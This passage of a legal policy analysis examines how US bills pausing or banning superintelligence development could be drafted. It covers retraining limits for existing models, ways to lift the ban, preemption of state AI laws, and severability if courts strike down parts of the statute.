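> During the pause, a person may operate a model completed before enactment, and may retrain it to correct a safety or security defect if all such retraining uses no more than 1 percent of the model's original training compute. The person shall report each retraining to the agency within 7 days.

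Because the 1 percent limit applies to the total, a company could not make a new model through a hundred small corrections. It could still make an old model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing power for each question, so the agency should also test existing models periodically.

Training runs already underway should stop. If developers could finish any run they had started, they would start as many as possible while Congress debated the bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in March as S. 4214, deals with the same problem. Under that bill, work on AI data centers could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to leave half-finished sites as they were. A developer could similarly keep a half-trained model offline until getting a permit.

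### Ways to lift the ban

Even a permanent federal ban lasts only until Congress repeals it, because no Congress can bind a later one. Some of the bill's supporters may not want a more lasting ban. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future." Drafters can decide whether the ban should also expire on a set date, or whether someone other than Congress should be able to lift it.

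| Exit | Who decides | Evidence that would count | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | Nobody | None | The ban ends |
| Agency finding | The head of the agency or its commissioners | Test results, proofs, a safety case | The ban continues |
| Vote of Congress | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Whatever persuades them | The ban continues |
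| Scientific consensus and public support | Unclear unless the statute names someone | Expert reviews and surveys; polls or elections | The ban continues |

A sunset clause makes Congress reconsider a law, which is sensible for an experiment. But the seven-year sunset in S. 2938, Hawley's bill before the Senate, ends only the testing program. Developers would still have a duty to take part in the program, and deploying an advanced system without taking part would still be illegal. Read literally, the bill would then forbid all deployment of advanced systems, because nobody can take part in a program that no longer exists. A court would probably avoid that reading, but the sunset should end the duty too.

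A sunset clause is a bad fit for a ban on superintelligence. In 1994 Congress banned many semiautomatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not extend it. If a superintelligence ban lapsed that way, developers could have the chips, data and code ready on the day it expired. A seven-year term may also be too short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which it says could take decades.

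If the ban lasted until an agency found that superintelligence is safe, its end would be tied to evidence. A similar California law has barred new nuclear plants since 1976, until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Almost fifty years later, the commission had still not made that finding. It would be hard to make without evidence because the commission can check whether a disposal site exists, whereas a finding that superintelligence is safe would be a prediction. After *Slaughter*, a president could keep replacing the agency's head until one signed the finding, and courts defer most to agencies on this kind of scientific prediction.

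### Congress and the consensus test

Under S. 4214, the moratorium on AI data centers would end only after Congress had passed laws that achieved a list of aims, such as requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing AI's economic gains with workers, and keeping data centers from raising electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

Only the express termination has much legal force. A future Congress could end the moratorium in one sentence without achieving any of the aims S. 4214 lists. That sentence should say that it overrides the list, or opponents could sue over whether the new laws "ensure" what S. 4214 requires. If Congress achieved every aim but left out that sentence, the moratorium would continue. S. 5493 would not end the moratorium either. Federal approval of advanced models would go some way toward the first aim, but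 S. 5493 does nothing about electricity bills.

The findings in S. 4214 quote a fourth test, from the Statement on Superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in October 2025. The statement's signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

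Both conditions are reasonable, but a statute would have to specify who measures them. Food law shows the risk of leaving that choice to companies. Since 1958, companies have not needed approval for an ingredient that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. The Food and Drug Administration has long let companies choose those experts and keep their conclusions private. For superintelligence, Congress could ask the National Academies of Sciences, which already advise it, to appoint a panel with no financial interest in AI companies and to survey researchers outside those companies.

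The survey would need to include a number for the risk as well as the word "safe". *An International Agreement* reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If better methods cut that to 1 percent, some researchers might call the technology safe, even though a 1 percent chance of killing 340 million Americans amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths.

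Public support is harder to establish, since the United States has no national referendum and poll results change with the wording of the question. Congress could delay any repeal until after the next congressional election, so that voters could first replace the members who voted for the repeal. A later Congress could cancel the delay, but it would have to do so openly.

The safest design lets only Congress lift the ban and has the Academies report every two years on whether the scientific condition is met. Congress could ignore the reports, but no single official could end the ban by signing a finding.

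Some people would make a halt depend on what other countries do. S. 4214 cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Using this as an exit condition would be dangerous if the ban lifted automatically when a foreign developer came close to superintelligence, because American companies would start racing to build it when it was already within reach. S. 4214 would instead put pressure on other countries by forbidding exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The export ban has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium unless Congress repealed it too.

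### Which state laws would remain

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can infer that it meant to, either because the two laws conflict or because federal law leaves no room for state regulation. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as leaving states no room to regulate radiation safety. When utilities challenged California's nuclear moratorium, the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 only because the state had cited the cost of unsolved waste disposal rather than safety. If an AI licensing law did not address state law, companies would argue that it likewise barred states from regulating AI safety.

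The draft Great American AI Act would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock considers this phrase narrower than "relating to," which would cover almost any law connected with AI, but broader than "expressly regulates," the wording in the federal law on junk email, which covers only state laws that name the subject. Bullock doubts that courts would limit preemption to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as some commentators expect, because courts usually look at what a law does. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law regulates.

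The draft also defines development broadly, from setting training objectives to deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Bullock therefore expects it to override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps laws on children's chatbots if companies can comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks it would do more harm by blocking new state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks grow. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and auditing that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

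The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that trade by preempting state law on only three functions, which seem to match the duties it imposes. A third approach is to let states set stricter rules than the federal ones but not weaker ones, as the Clean Air Act does for most factories and power plants.

| State law | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Preempted | Probably preempted in large part | Survive where they are at least as strict |
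| Texas law on AI that produces child abuse material | Almost certainly preempted | Probably survives | Survives |
| Idaho's law on chatbots and children | Uncertain | Probably survives | Survives |
| A future state ban on training superintelligence | Almost certainly preempted | Probably survives | Survives if at least as strict |

A superintelligence statute should make the federal ban a minimum that states can add to. If a president refused to enforce the federal ban, state attorneys general could still enforce their states' bans, and a president cannot pardon a state crime. Companies would fairly object to fifty definitions of superintelligence, so Congress could let states add penalties and enforcement but require them to use the federal tests. The case for uniform national rules is stronger for permits, since fifty reviews of one training run would add delay without much new information.

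### What should survive a partial defeat in court

When a court finds one part of a statute unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest can stand, a question called severability. Judges ask whether the remaining parts can work and whether Congress would have wanted them without the invalid one. When the Supreme Court struck down the job protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it left the bureau intact. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a whole federal law on sports betting after finding one provision invalid.

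A clause saying that the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part usually helps, but it can't replace the part that was lost. If a court found the definition of superintelligence too vague for a criminal law, the ban would have nothing to apply to. Congress can write a replacement in advance, as it did in a 1985 law on the federal deficit. That law gave an official who answered to Congress the power to order spending cuts, and included a backup procedure in case the courts struck down that power. The Supreme Court did so in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the backup took effect. An AI statute could provide that if its general definition were struck down, the tested traits and a compute ceiling would replace it.

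If a court found part of the agency's structure unlawful, it should strike down only that part. If the agency could no longer act at all, its powers should pass to a named cabinet secretary. Otherwise, no one could issue licenses, and the licensing requirement would become a ban on all advanced training. If a court struck down the fines or the power to dissolve companies, the stop orders and the remaining penalties should stay in force.

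If a court strikes down one provision, the provisions that depend on it should also become void. For example, the clause that bars late challenges to an order should not remain in force if the right to challenge the order in court is struck down. Preemption needs similar treatment, because if a court struck down federal licensing but left the preemption clause in force, neither the federal government nor the states could require a license. The statute should therefore say that state laws take effect again as soon as the federal rules that displaced them stop applying.
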